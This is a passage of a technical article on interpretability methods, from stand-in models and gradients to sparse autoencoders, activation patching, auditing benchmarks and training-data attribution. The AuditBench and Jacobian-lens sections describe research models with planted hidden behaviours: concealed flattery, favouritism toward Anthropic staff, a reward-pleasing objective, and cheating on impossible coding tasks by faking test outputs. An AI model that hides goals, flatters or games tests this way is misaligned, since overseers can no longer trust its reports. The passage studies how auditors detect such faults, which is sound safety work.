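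Qwen, the stand-in, did worst on mistakes it didn't share with the target. When a closed model gave a wrong answer and Qwen gave the right one, the two models shared a top sentence in only 40% to 49% of high-support cases, compared with 66% to 80% when both made the same mistake. People usually want an explanation because an answer looks wrong, so a stand-in that performs well on average may fail on the cases they care about.

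A fix tested on an open stand-in may not work on the closed model. Chlenski and colleagues used software to optimise a system prompt for each model, then tried each prompt on the other models. On average, models were slightly less accurate with a prompt optimised for another model than with their original prompt. A deployer who rewrites a prompt until an open model behaves well still has to test it on the closed one.

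### Why other studies report better results

LIME and Kernel SHAP explain a model's output by querying the model on many altered copies of the input, which is expensive for large language models. With 1,000 copies per input, explaining 50 inputs takes 50,000 queries, which *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) prices at more than $100 for GPT-4o. The paper reports that explanations computed on cheap models cost 88.2% less and reach over 90% of the fidelity of explanations computed on the target model itself.

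They test a stand-in before using it. For each sampled input, they calculate

d = fidelity of the stand-in's explanation − 0.9 × fidelity of the target's own explanation

They sample up to 50 inputs, stopping once they are 99% confident that the average of d is above or below zero. A stand-in passes if the average is above zero. They then use a passing stand-in only for inputs on which both models give the same answer, and query the target directly for the rest. In their experiments, 98.9% of the stand-ins that passed were correctly passed. The savings depend on the task. For GPT-4o, the stand-ins that passed cut costs by about 71% on average for LIME explanations of exam questions.

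The two studies measure different things under the name of fidelity. For Liu and colleagues, an explanation is faithful if its formula predicts the target's answers to altered inputs. Suppose a prompt contains sentences A and B, each counting as 1 if present and 0 if deleted:

stand-in's log-odds of "yes" = −1 + 4A + 2B

target's log-odds of "yes" = −1 + 2A + 4B

Both models answer "yes" if either sentence is present and "no" if both are missing, so the stand-in's formula predicts the target's answer every time and scores 100%. But the formula ranks A as more important, although B matters twice as much as A in the target. The score is fair if an investigator wants to know what she can delete without changing the answer, but it would mislead her if she wanted to name the main reason for that answer.

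Liu and colleagues' practical results fit this reading. They used stand-ins to choose which worked examples to cut from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. On average, these cuts were 91.7% as large as cuts based on GPT-4o's own explanations.

The tasks also differ. In one of Liu and colleagues' main tests, a model classifies a sentence as positive or negative, and a word like "dreadful" will probably affect any competent model's answer. BoolQ instead requires a model to find the relevant fact in a passage.

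Screening accounts for part of the gap as well. Chlenski and colleagues' medians include every pair of models and every question with usable log-probabilities. When they kept only questions that both models answered correctly, the open-to-closed median for attributions rose from 0.404 to 0.531. Screening also removes bad stand-ins. In Liu and colleagues' sentiment test, explanations from Qwen 2.5-7B predicted GPT-4o's answers to altered sentences 89% of the time, but those from the much smaller 0.5B version did so 26% of the time. The 0.5B version was an outlier in Chlenski and colleagues' experiments too.

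Picov and Goru's method, RoPE-LIME, queries the closed model once, without a screening step, and keeps the answer. An open Qwen model then calculates how much less probable that answer becomes when parts of the prompt are removed. The method works for free text and needs no log-probabilities from the closed model, so it would run even for GPT-6 Astra. On 50 exam questions, Picov and Goru compared the method's scores with the words that people had marked as influential. Agreement was 0.508 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.368 for an earlier method that repeatedly queries GPT-4o mini. They did not compare the scores with the closed model's own attributions, so the closed model may have relied on other words.

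### Testing a stand-in before relying on it

An investigator should measure attribution agreement on the target's own queries, because results from BoolQ may not hold for leases or insurance claims. Suppose a property company's assistant uses a hosted model that returns log-probabilities to answer 1,000 yes-or-no questions a month about leases of 20 sentences each. Explaining every answer directly takes 21,000 queries a month.

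Before seeing any results that might tempt it to lower its threshold, the company decides to use the stand-in only if it can be 95% confident that both models have the same top sentence in at least 80% of cases. It then runs the stand-in on 300 logged questions and, from those where both models gave the same answer, keeps the 100 with the highest support. Explaining these 100 on the target takes 2,100 queries. The company counts a match only if deleting the sentence moves both models' log-odds in the same direction, because r² would not show whether the directions agree.

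If 90 of the 100 match, the true rate is probably between 83% and 94%, and the stand-in passes. If 85 match, the range is 77% to 91%, and the company keeps querying the target. Even a stand-in that passes may save less than the published figures suggest. If a third of each month's questions meet the same conditions, the other 667 questions still need about 14,000 direct queries, so the company saves a third of the cost.

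Some log-probabilities will be missing because APIs return them only for the most likely words. When the target gives "yes" a probability near 1, for example, "no" may not be on the list. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) found no closed model since GPT-3 and Jurassic-1 that provides log-probabilities for words the user chooses. The company should leave these cases out and report how many there were. When Chlenski and colleagues filled such gaps with extreme values, the open-to-closed median fell from 0.404 to 0.165.

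If the service returns only text, the same test would take 210,000 calls, or about $9,450 at 4.5 cents each. A cheaper test is to send the target the full prompt, the prompt without the stand-in's top sentence, and the prompt without another sentence of similar length, 20 times each. This takes 60 calls per question, or $270 for 100 questions. It can detect whether the top sentence has a large effect on the target, but it cannot rule out that another sentence matters more.

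Whatever the test shows, the company should explain disputed answers by querying the target, since stand-ins are least reliable when the target is wrong. It should also repeat the test when the hosted model changes. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite gave identical results in five consecutive runs, but its attributions differed measurably from those Chlenski and colleagues had collected about two months earlier.

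## Explaining a model whose weights are available

The property company would not need a stand-in if it ran its lease assistant on an open model. It could study the same model its tenants use and run every query method without paying for each call. It could also record the activations and gradients for an answer, and change an activation partway through the computation to see whether the answer changes.

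Recording activations shows only correlation. If the same pattern of activations appears whenever the assistant refuses a request, the pattern may cause the refusals or merely accompany them. To find out, the company has to change the pattern and run the model again. The main methods differ in whether they change activations or only record them, and in what they need besides the weights.

| Method | Result | What it needs besides the weights | What the result supports |
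|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | A score for each part of the input | A reference input | An estimate of each part's effect, which deletion can confirm |
| Probe | A reading of one chosen concept | Hundreds of labelled examples | Correlation: the activations carry the information |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of active features | An autoencoder trained on that very model | Correlation: the feature is active when the behaviour occurs |
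| Activation patching | The change in the answer after replacing an activation | Two matching prompts and many runs | Cause, for that pair of prompts |

All four need memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB and needs a server, while one with 2 billion takes up 4 GB and fits on a laptop. Llama 3.3 70B produces 8,192 numbers for each token at each of its 80 layers, so recording them for a 2,000-token prompt takes another 2.6 GB. Storing the weights at one byte each halves their size but changes the model slightly, so the company should compress the model it studies only if it also compresses the one it deploys.

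### Gradient attributions

Software can calculate the gradient of an answer with respect to every part of the input at once, using a few times the computation needed to produce the answer. Deleting one token at a time from a 2,000-token prompt would take 2,001 runs of the model.

A plain gradient can miss an important feature because it describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose a risk score rises by 0.3 for each missed payment and stops rising at 0.9. For an applicant with five missed payments, the gradient is zero because one more or one fewer wouldn't change the score, even though missed payments account for all of it.

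Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one:

scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the reference, and α runs from 0 to 1. With a reference of no missed payments, the gradient is 0.3 for the first three-fifths of the line and zero after that. The average gradient is 0.18, and multiplying it by the five missed payments gives 0.9.

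The fraud model from earlier shows how this compares with the query methods. Suppose the bank obtains the weights and finds that the model calculates

score = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.1B + 0.3AB

where A is 1 for a foreign payment and B is 1 for a late one. The plain gradients at the suspicious payment are 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, the same as the leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients, starting from a midday payment at home, gives 0.45 and 0.25, which are the Shapley values. The two methods can disagree on a real neural network, but integrated gradients is much cheaper. It usually needs between a few dozen and a few hundred gradient calculations, however many features there are.

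The scores should add up to the difference between the actual output and the reference output. Checking this is more useful here than for Kernel SHAP, because the calculation does not force the total to be right. If the total is wrong, the investigator should use more points along the line.

Text causes an extra difficulty. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers, and the method moves gradually from the reference's numbers to the real ones. The points in between don't correspond to any token, so the model's response to them may mean little. An investigator can check the result by deleting the highest-scoring sentence and running the model again.

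### Probes

Suppose the property company worries that its assistant gives different advice to tenants with children. It writes 1,000 questions, half of which imply that the tenant has children, and records the activation h at the last token of each question in a middle layer. It then trains a probe, which is a small classifier that learns a list of weights w and a constant b:

probability of "has children" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

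The company trains the probe on 800 questions and tests it on the other 200. Only the test result counts, because with 8,192 numbers in each activation and 800 examples, a probe can almost always fit its training labels perfectly, even if they are shuffled.

If the probe is right on 95% of the test questions, the activations almost certainly contain something that separates the two groups, but it may not be information about the tenant's children. If the questions about families are longer, for example, the probe may have learned to detect length, so the company should match the two groups on length and wording. Even with matched groups, the probe cannot show that the assistant uses the information when it gives advice. The company can test that by changing only the mention of children in its queries and comparing the answers.

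### Sparse autoencoders

A probe finds only what its builder thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, so it can turn up something nobody expected. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from a dictionary of thousands:

h ≈ b + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction that the autoencoder learned, and each a is the strength of that feature in this activation. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

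(distance between h and its approximation)² + λ × (a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + …)

The second term penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation is (3, 4). The autoencoder could use the first two directions with strengths of 3 and 4, which add up to 7, or the third alone with a strength of 5, which gives a smaller penalty.

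A person or another language model then reads the passages where each feature is strongest and gives the feature a name. The name is an interpretation and may be wrong.

The main obstacle is getting an autoencoder for the right model. Someone has to record the model's activations on a very large amount of text and train the autoencoder on them, usually for one layer at a time. For activations of 8,192 numbers, an autoencoder with 65,536 features has about a billion weights. *J-Space* (2026), an article by a member of the Hugging Face community, notes that the cost of training is a barrier outside large laboratories. Most investigators therefore depend on published autoencoders, such as Gemma Scope for some of Google's Gemma models. A published autoencoder may have no feature for behaviour that a company added by fine-tuning its model.

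### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a particular activation affects the answer. The property company takes a lease that says tenants "may" keep dogs and makes a copy that says "cannot". For the question of whether dogs are allowed, the log-odds of "yes" are 2.2 with the original lease and −1.8 with the copy. The company runs the copy again, but at one token and one layer it replaces the activation with the one recorded from the original. Suppose the log-odds rise to 1.2. The share of the difference that this restores is

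(patched − copy) / (original − copy) = (1.2 + 1.8) / (2.2 + 1.8) = 75%

The replaced activation therefore carries information that changes the answer, at least for these two leases. The company still doesn't know what the activation represents.

Testing a replacement at every token of a 600-token lease and at each of 80 layers takes 48,000 runs. Gradients can estimate the effects of all these replacements at once, and the company can then run the twenty most promising. The two prompts also have to line up token by token, which is easy when they differ by only one word but hard when they are two real complaints.

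A patch that leaves the output unchanged is weaker evidence than one that changes it. Another part of the model may supply the same information, just as deleting either copy of a repeated sentence had no visible effect while the other remained. Replacing an activation can also create a combination that never occurs in normal use, so the model's response may be misleading, like a credit model's score for a 19-year-old with 25 years in one job. Engineers also use this write access to correct a model's behaviour by steering it, but that does not explain the behaviour.

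### What Anthropic could do with Claude's weights

Only Anthropic and people it admits can use these methods on Claude. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, recorded and changed activations in several Claude models to find concepts that the models used without writing them down. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, relies on a table of gradients for each layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts:

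J = average of (change in the last layer's activation / change in this layer's activation)

Multiplying an activation by J estimates what it will usually become by the last layer. The model's final step then converts the result into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are the ones the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

One prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. That result is easy to accept because anyone who knows the answer expects it. Gurnee and colleagues tested it by replacing the "spider" part of the activations with "ant" and leaving the rest unchanged. Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6.

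They repeated this on 50 prompts that also required an unstated intermediate step. The exchange produced the expected answer in 70% of trials on Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Haiku 4.5. These are good results for an intervention inside a large model, but the lens would still have explained many answers incompletely or wrongly.

Another experiment showed why reading an activation is not enough to explain a model's behavior. Claude received a passage in Spanish, and the lens showed the word "Spanish" whether the task was to continue the passage or to name an author who wrote in that language. When the researchers swapped the representation of "Spanish" for that of "French", the author changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. A probe for the language could have succeeded in both tasks, even though only naming the author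 depended on the swapped representation.

Gurnee and colleagues tested probes on 90 prompts with an unstated step. They split each probe's direction into a part that the lens could express in words and a remainder. Swapping the verbal part changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder, even though the verbal part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation the probe captured.

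The lens also picked up signs of an objective planted in one model, which was to please the automated scorers used in training. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 words for that model even when someone asked it to multiply 17 by 23, and never appeared for a comparison model without the objective. But the researchers knew which words to count. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice them in a list of mostly ordinary words such as "chat" and "assistant".

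Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge other limits of the tool. It names only concepts that fit in a single token, some readings make no sense, and a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates these concepts.

Outsiders can test the method on open models but can't repeat the experiments on Claude. *J-Space* applied the lens to a small Gemma model with 34 layers, and "spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24. This reproduced the reading on one prompt, but not the exchange that showed causation. Anthropic's public summary reports that Claude interacted normally without these representations but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". *J-Space* is more cautious, saying that removing more of them, or removing them in later layers, could also make Claude's text less coherent.

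### AuditBench: does access to the weights find more?

A tool can produce accurate readings that do not help its user. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how much different tools helped an investigator find planted behaviours. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 behaviours that it did not disclose when asked. For example, one model always flattered its users, and another gave Anthropic researchers only praise but treated everyone else normally.

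The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, used any additional tool it had, and finished with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if one of the guesses described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 tool configurations 16 times on each model, for a total of 11,648 runs.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which needed no access to the model's internals. A helper model wrote many varied openings in plain text, and the tool had the model continue them outside the usual chat format. Chat services usually add that format themselves, so a customer of a hosted model may not be able to use this tool, even though it works through queries.

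Tools that needed the weights (white-box tools) helped less, and how much they helped depended on how the model had learned its behaviour. Among models that were easier to question, the gain was clearest for those that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. Success on these rose from 40.2% with chat to an average of 46.9% with the five white-box tools. Success stayed at about 34% on the easier-to-question models that had learned from example conversations. On models that were harder to question, the white-box tools did worse than chat alone, by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average.

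Sparse autoencoders helped little overall but a lot in one case. In that case, the model was sceptical of AI regulation when discussing specific laws. The agent discovered this in one of 16 runs with chat and in eight with an autoencoder, whose features related to regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. With each of two query-only tools, it succeeded in 15.

### The tool-to-agent gap

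Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools revealed useful evidence when tested separately but did not help the agent find the behaviour. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem was that the agent did not use its tools. When it could ask for plain-text continuations but had to write the openings itself, it never asked for any in two-thirds of runs. The helper model removed this problem by writing the openings, which is why the same technique went from doing no better than chat to producing the best result in the study.

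Other tools distracted the agent. One altered the model's activations to make it more honest, but its answers then often described faults it did not have. The agent pursued these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%, well below its rate with chat alone.

The agent did not always guess correctly, even with relevant evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produced the expected test results without solving the problem. The autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding instead of testing for cheating.

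Sheshadri and colleagues think the gap may narrow as agents improve. Their investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, was a small model, and a stronger one might have done more with the same readings. However, a later experiment with stronger investigators gives little reason to expect that better agents alone will narrow the gap. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. Opus saw the conversation and, in some trials, could also use one of three tools for reading activations, including sparse autoencoders. None of the tools improved its predictions. Tests with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same result.

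The tools' output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour but almost never connected them, so the investigator had to guess at the cause from a correlation. For one tool that describes activations in ordinary language, the output explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the changes that did affect the behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues originally found the causes by editing prompts, which requires only queries. For example, Gemma 3 27B misread a short program in 26 of 30 answers. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min", but "max" was not the largest number the program could return. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30 answers. A full investigation by prompt editing costs about $1–2. The study excluded patching because an investigator could have used it to obtain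 the answer instead of predicting it, so the negative result applies only to tools that read activations.

### When gradients helped

Gradient attributions did better in a test where researchers knew exactly what each answer depended on. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) used 720 small language models that made yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, based on ten input fields. Each model followed a hidden rule involving one to four of the fields. Some models explained their rule correctly, some gave no explanation, and some confidently described a different rule. An AI investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, with or without the output of one tool, and predicted the model's decisions on new cases.

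When the models explained themselves correctly, asking them for their reasons worked at least as well as any tool that needed the weights. When their explanations were missing or false, gradient methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests that gradients reflected which fields affected the decision, while most other readings mainly reflected which fields were present and their values.

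They also prove a limit on what any tool can add for an investigator who makes the best possible use of the evidence:

0 ≤ gain in accuracy ≤ √(I / 2)

I is the information about the model's decisions that the tool's output adds to the queries and the model's own explanation. It is measured in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. If I is 0.005, the gain cannot exceed 5 percentage points. An impressive reading of a model's internals may therefore add nothing if a few queries would have revealed the same thing.

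Both this experiment and AuditBench used autoencoders made before the researchers trained the new behaviour into the models. Autoencoders trained on the altered models might have done better, though few investigators could afford to train one for each model they examine.

*How to train your model organism* (2026) also suggests that queries work best when a model's chain of thought shows its reasons. In audits of models with planted biases on clinical questions, the success of query-only audits correlated (0.79) with how often the chains of thought explicitly used the bias. If a provider hides the chain of thought, or it no longer mentions the bias, an auditor loses some of that advantage and has more reason to ask for gradients.

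### The dispute over audit access

Casper and colleagues argue that queries alone are insufficient for a rigorous audit. They point out that an auditor cannot try every input, and that a developer who knows the test questions can correct those answers without fixing the underlying fault. An auditor with the weights can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model fail. She can also fine-tune the model to see whether a dangerous ability remains after safety training has suppressed it.

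Cen and Alur regard query access as the necessary minimum because it provides evidence from the deployed system itself. Training data and procedures cannot provide this evidence, since the same data or procedure can produce models that behave differently. Weights are specific to one model, but they do not include the prompts, filters and thresholds that also affect the live service's responses to queries.

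In Cen and Alur's scheme, further access depends on the requirement under test, which they write as g(f) ≤ 0, where f is the system and g measures how far it exceeds a permitted limit. Two of their examples, in simplified form, lead to very different audits:

equal treatment: g(f) = |approval rate for women − approval rate for men| − limit

worst case: g(f) = greatest harm from any input − limit

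An auditor can estimate approval rates from a random sample of applications, but not the greatest possible harm. Casper and colleagues' case for access to weights is strongest when she needs to estimate that harm. If 3,000 random queries produce no failure, she can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. But a service with a million similar requests a day could still fail on nearly 1,000 of them, and an attacker would not choose requests at random.

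The starting presumption also affects how much access a company will offer. If the auditor presumes that the company complies and has to prove otherwise, the company benefits from revealing little. If the auditor presumes that it doesn't comply, the company has to supply convincing evidence, which gives it a reason to open the model.

The two papers agree on more than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur accept that queries are not always enough, and cite Casper and colleagues on how greater access helps in correcting a fault. Casper and colleagues do not propose replacing queries, since anyone with the weights can also query the model. The papers still disagree about how much access an auditor should have by default. Cen and Alur would have an auditor justify each step beyond queries, while Casper and colleagues would expect a rigorous audit to include more than queries from the start.

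In AuditBench, the auditing agent sometimes did worse with an additional tool, even though it kept its chat access and could have ignored the tool. This supports starting with well-designed queries and asking for weights with a particular test in mind, such as a gradient search for failures or a patch to confirm a suspected cause.

This result does not refute Casper and colleagues, because the agent neither searched for worst-case inputs with gradients nor fine-tuned the models. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that their models learned the behaviours through narrow training, which may leave clearer internal traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training. An auditor looking for such a fault might get even less help from the activations than the agent did.

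## Tracing behaviour back to training data

A company can use a model's weights to find out which activations an answer depends on, but not why training produced them. Data attribution is a way to look for the reason in the training data. It estimates how the output would differ if certain examples had been absent.

In the refused-loan case, the provider suspects that the refusal was caused by a batch of old records in which a zero meant "no fixed address". It can test this by retraining the credit model without the batch and rerunning the application. Training involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the examples, so the provider should train several models with the batch and several without it. The lender's limit is a 20% chance of default. If five models trained on all the data put the applicant's chance between 22% and 26%, and five trained without the batch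 put it between 11% and 13%, the batch caused the refusal.

The effect of a single record is harder to test. Removing one might move the estimate by a hundredth of a percentage point, which no practical number of retrainings could distinguish from random variation. The provider can instead fix every random choice, so that the same data always produces the same model. Any change then comes from the data, but the result applies only to that training run.

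### Retraining and datamodels

To score many examples by retraining, researchers train a model on each of many random subsets of the data and fit a formula to the outputs:

output ≈ constant + Σ scoreᵢ × (1 if example i was in the subset, 0 if not)

The fitted formula is called a datamodel. LIME fits the same kind of formula to the parts of an input, but a datamodel needs a training run for each sample, while LIME needs only a query. Scoring 1,000 examples by ordinary least squares takes more than 1,000 runs, although fewer may be enough if most examples have no effect. The formula can then predict the result of removing any subset of the examples without further training, if their effects roughly add up.

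### The influence formula

Influence functions use the gradients of a trained model to estimate the result of retraining it. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them from statistics, where they date from the 1970s.

Let L(z, w) be the error on example z when the model has weights w. Training finds the weights that minimise the average error over n examples, so the average gradient there is zero. Now add a little extra weight ε to example z. The minimum moves by some amount Δ, to a point where the gradient is zero again. For a small move, this means

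0 ≈ εg + (H + εh)Δ

Here g is the gradient of the error on z. H is the average curvature, also called the Hessian, which measures how fast the average gradient changes as the weights move, and h is the curvature of the error on z alone. When ε is tiny, so is εh, and Koh and Liang drop it:

Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹g

Each example has a share of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n:

change in weights ≈ (1/n) × H⁻¹g

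Multiplying this by the gradient of the error on a particular question q gives the estimated change in that error:

change in error on q ≈ (1/n) × g_q · H⁻¹g

A small example shows how good the estimate is. Fit y = wx to the points (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 3) and (4, 0), where the last label is a mistake and should have been 4. With ½(y − wx)² as the error, the best w is

Σxy / Σx² = 14 / 30 = 0.467

The model predicts 1.867 for the mislabelled point instead of 0, so g is 4 × 1.867 = 7.467. The average curvature is the average of x², which is 30 / 4 = 7.5. The estimated change in w from removing the point is therefore ¼ × 7.467 / 7.5 = 0.249, which would raise w to 0.716. Refitting the model to the other three points gives w = 14 / 14 = 1.0.

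The estimate falls short because the mislabelled point has high leverage, meaning that it supplies a large share of the total curvature (16 of the 30 units, or 53%). Removing the point removes that share, but the formula still includes it. Restoring the term that Koh and Liang dropped reduces the curvature from 7.5 to 7.5 − 16 / 4 = 3.5. The estimated change becomes ¼ × 7.467 / 3.5 = 0.533, which gives w = 1.0 exactly. The correction is exact here only because the error is a quadratic function of w.

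| Point removed | Leverage | Estimated w | Exact w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3% | 0.449 | 0.448 |
| (2, 2) | 13% | 0.396 | 0.385 |
| (3, 3) | 30% | 0.307 | 0.238 |
| (4, 0) | 53% | 0.716 | 1.000 |

The estimates correctly rank the four points by the size of their effect, but understate the largest effect by more than half. In a training set of millions, a single example rarely has much influence, but a large batch of similar records can.

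Koh and Liang also used influence scores to explain errors that they had deliberately caused. They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to hospital. Beforehand, they removed 20 of the 24 children from the data, leaving four, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children. The reason was hard to find from the model's coefficients, because 14 of its 127 fields had a larger coefficient than the field that marked a patient as a child. But when Koh and Liang calculated influence scores for one misjudged child, the four children in the training data had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient.

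An investigator should check what the sign of a score means before using the score, because conventions differ. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score means that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction. Some software instead gives positive scores to harmful examples. Orgad and colleagues note that engineers also use these scores to clean training data.

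### Making the calculation affordable

The Hessian has one entry for every pair of weights, so for a model with 4 billion weights it has 16 billion billion entries, too many to store. K-FAC and its refinement, EK-FAC, approximate the Hessian one layer at a time with pairs of smaller tables. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full Hessian would have 281 trillion entries. K-FAC replaces it with two tables of about 17 million entries each.

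TRAK calculates a gradient for every training example on a few trained models, then compresses each gradient to a short list of numbers using a random projection that roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are. It then corrects for curvature using these short lists. With five models and a million examples, this takes about five million gradient calculations, and explaining a hundred outputs takes hardly more computation than explaining one.

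TracIn needs no curvature because it follows the course of training. A training step on example z moves the weights by −(step size) × g, which lowers the error on question q by about (step size) × g_q · g. TracIn adds up these reductions over several saved checkpoints:

influence of z on q ≈ Σ step size × (g_q · g)

Influence estimates depend on which checkpoints someone saved. In the four-point example, a model that starts at w = 0 predicts 0 for the mislabelled point, which matches its wrong label. The point's gradient is therefore zero, so a checkpoint saved at the start would give it no influence. By the end of training, its gradient is the largest of the four.

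*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a newer method, calculates the influence of every example through the whole training run without approximating the curvature. It gives each example a weight of 1 and works backwards from the finished model. At each training step, it reloads the saved state, records how that step's examples affected the output, and carries the gradient back to the previous step. To predict the effect of removing a group of examples, it adds up their influence scores and reverses the sign. The method fixes all the random choices in training, so the scores describe one particular run. Training must also be "smooth", meaning that small changes to the data have steady, predictable effects, and engineers may have to alter their usual training method to achieve this.

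Explaining one output with MAGIC costs three to five times as much as training the model. If training costs $10,000, explaining one output costs $30,000 to $50,000, and explaining a hundred costs $3 million to $5 million. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost for large sets of outputs. One backward pass can measure a weighted combination of many outputs, so the method estimates the separate scores from a few well-chosen passes. The paper tests this on language models of up to 92 million weights.

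### Searching the corpus

Someone who has the training text but not the model can still search the text. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that the Allen Institute for AI built to do this for its OLMo models. The tool finds the longest passages of an answer that also occur word for word in the training data. Its index lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so the tool can find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list. In a corpus of three trillion tokens, this takes about 42 comparisons. The tool then ranks the matching documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight.

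A match shows that the passage was in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without it. A phrase such as "the tenant is responsible for" probably occurs in thousands of leases, and removing any one of them would change nothing. The search can also miss a true source if the model has reworded it. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. The tool did well on fragments of seven tokens, but on fragments longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival on a 100-point ranking scale, because each new name broke up a passage that would otherwise have matched.

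| Method | What it needs | Main cost | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without a group | Training data, code and settings | At least one training run per group | Cause, for that group |
| Datamodels | Training data, code and settings | Many training runs | Estimated effect of removing any subset |
| Influence functions | Training data, final weights, approximate curvature | A gradient for every example | Estimated effect of each example, often poor for large networks |
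| TracIn | Training data, saved checkpoints, step sizes | A gradient for every example at every checkpoint | Estimate of which examples lowered the error during training |
| TRAK | Training data, a few trained models | A gradient for every example on every model | Estimated effect of each example, often poor for large networks |
| MAGIC | Training data and a run that can be replayed exactly | Three to five training runs per output | Accurate predictions for small removals, if training was short |
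| Corpus search | Training text only | An index of the corpus | A match, with no evidence of cause |

### Agreement with retraining

Researchers test these estimates by removing random subsets of the data, retraining the model on the rest, and comparing the actual changes in its error with the predicted changes. The usual measure is the linear datamodeling score, a rank correlation in which 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

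Early tests were encouraging. In 2017, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of retraining a simple classifier of handwritten digits. For a small neural network with 2,616 weights, the correlation between the predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

Researchers grew more doubtful of influence estimates as they moved to larger networks. The formula assumes that training stopped at a minimum, where the error curves upwards in every direction, but neural networks seldom reach one. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant to the curvature. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) found that such remedies change what the formula measures, so it no longer estimates the effect of removing an example and retraining. In the four-point example, adding 7.5 to the curvature would halve the estimated change. In a network with many weights, damping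 shrinks the estimated change more in some directions than in others, which can change how the examples rank by influence. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), several recent studies of language models found that influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of reweighting or filtering the data.

Ilyas and Engstrom's 2025 tests showed that the problem was large but solvable in some settings. When they removed random 1% subsets of an image classifier's training data, MAGIC's predictions scored 0.96 and the best older method's scored 0.25. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion weights, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's accuracy declined as they removed more data, because the method estimates the effects of small changes to the data.

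However, fine-tuning is short, and MAGIC failed on a complete training run of a much smaller model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 86 million weights from scratch on web text and arithmetic. As they worked backwards through training, the gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% at each step. At that rate, it would multiply by more than 10⁵⁰ over the run's 30,518 steps, but a standard 32-bit number cannot exceed about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Almost 45% of the scores overflowed. Limiting the growth made all the scores finite, but their agreement with retraining was only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs, which was not clearly better than chance.

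Over 100 steps, growth of 0.5% per step multiplies the gradient by only 1.6, and MAGIC worked well over stretches of that length. For a model with 152 million weights, its scores for four such stretches agreed with retraining at 0.86 to 0.99. An investigator can therefore use MAGIC to learn which examples mattered while a skill was forming, but not to measure how much each example in the full training data contributed to an answer.

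Lee and colleagues also found that patterns across whole types of data repeated between training runs, but the scores of individual blocks of text did not. When they changed the random seed, the batch size or the training algorithm, the rankings of the same blocks correlated at 0.09 at most. A developer who names the ten documents behind an answer may therefore be right about one run, but would find ten others after a second run on the same data.

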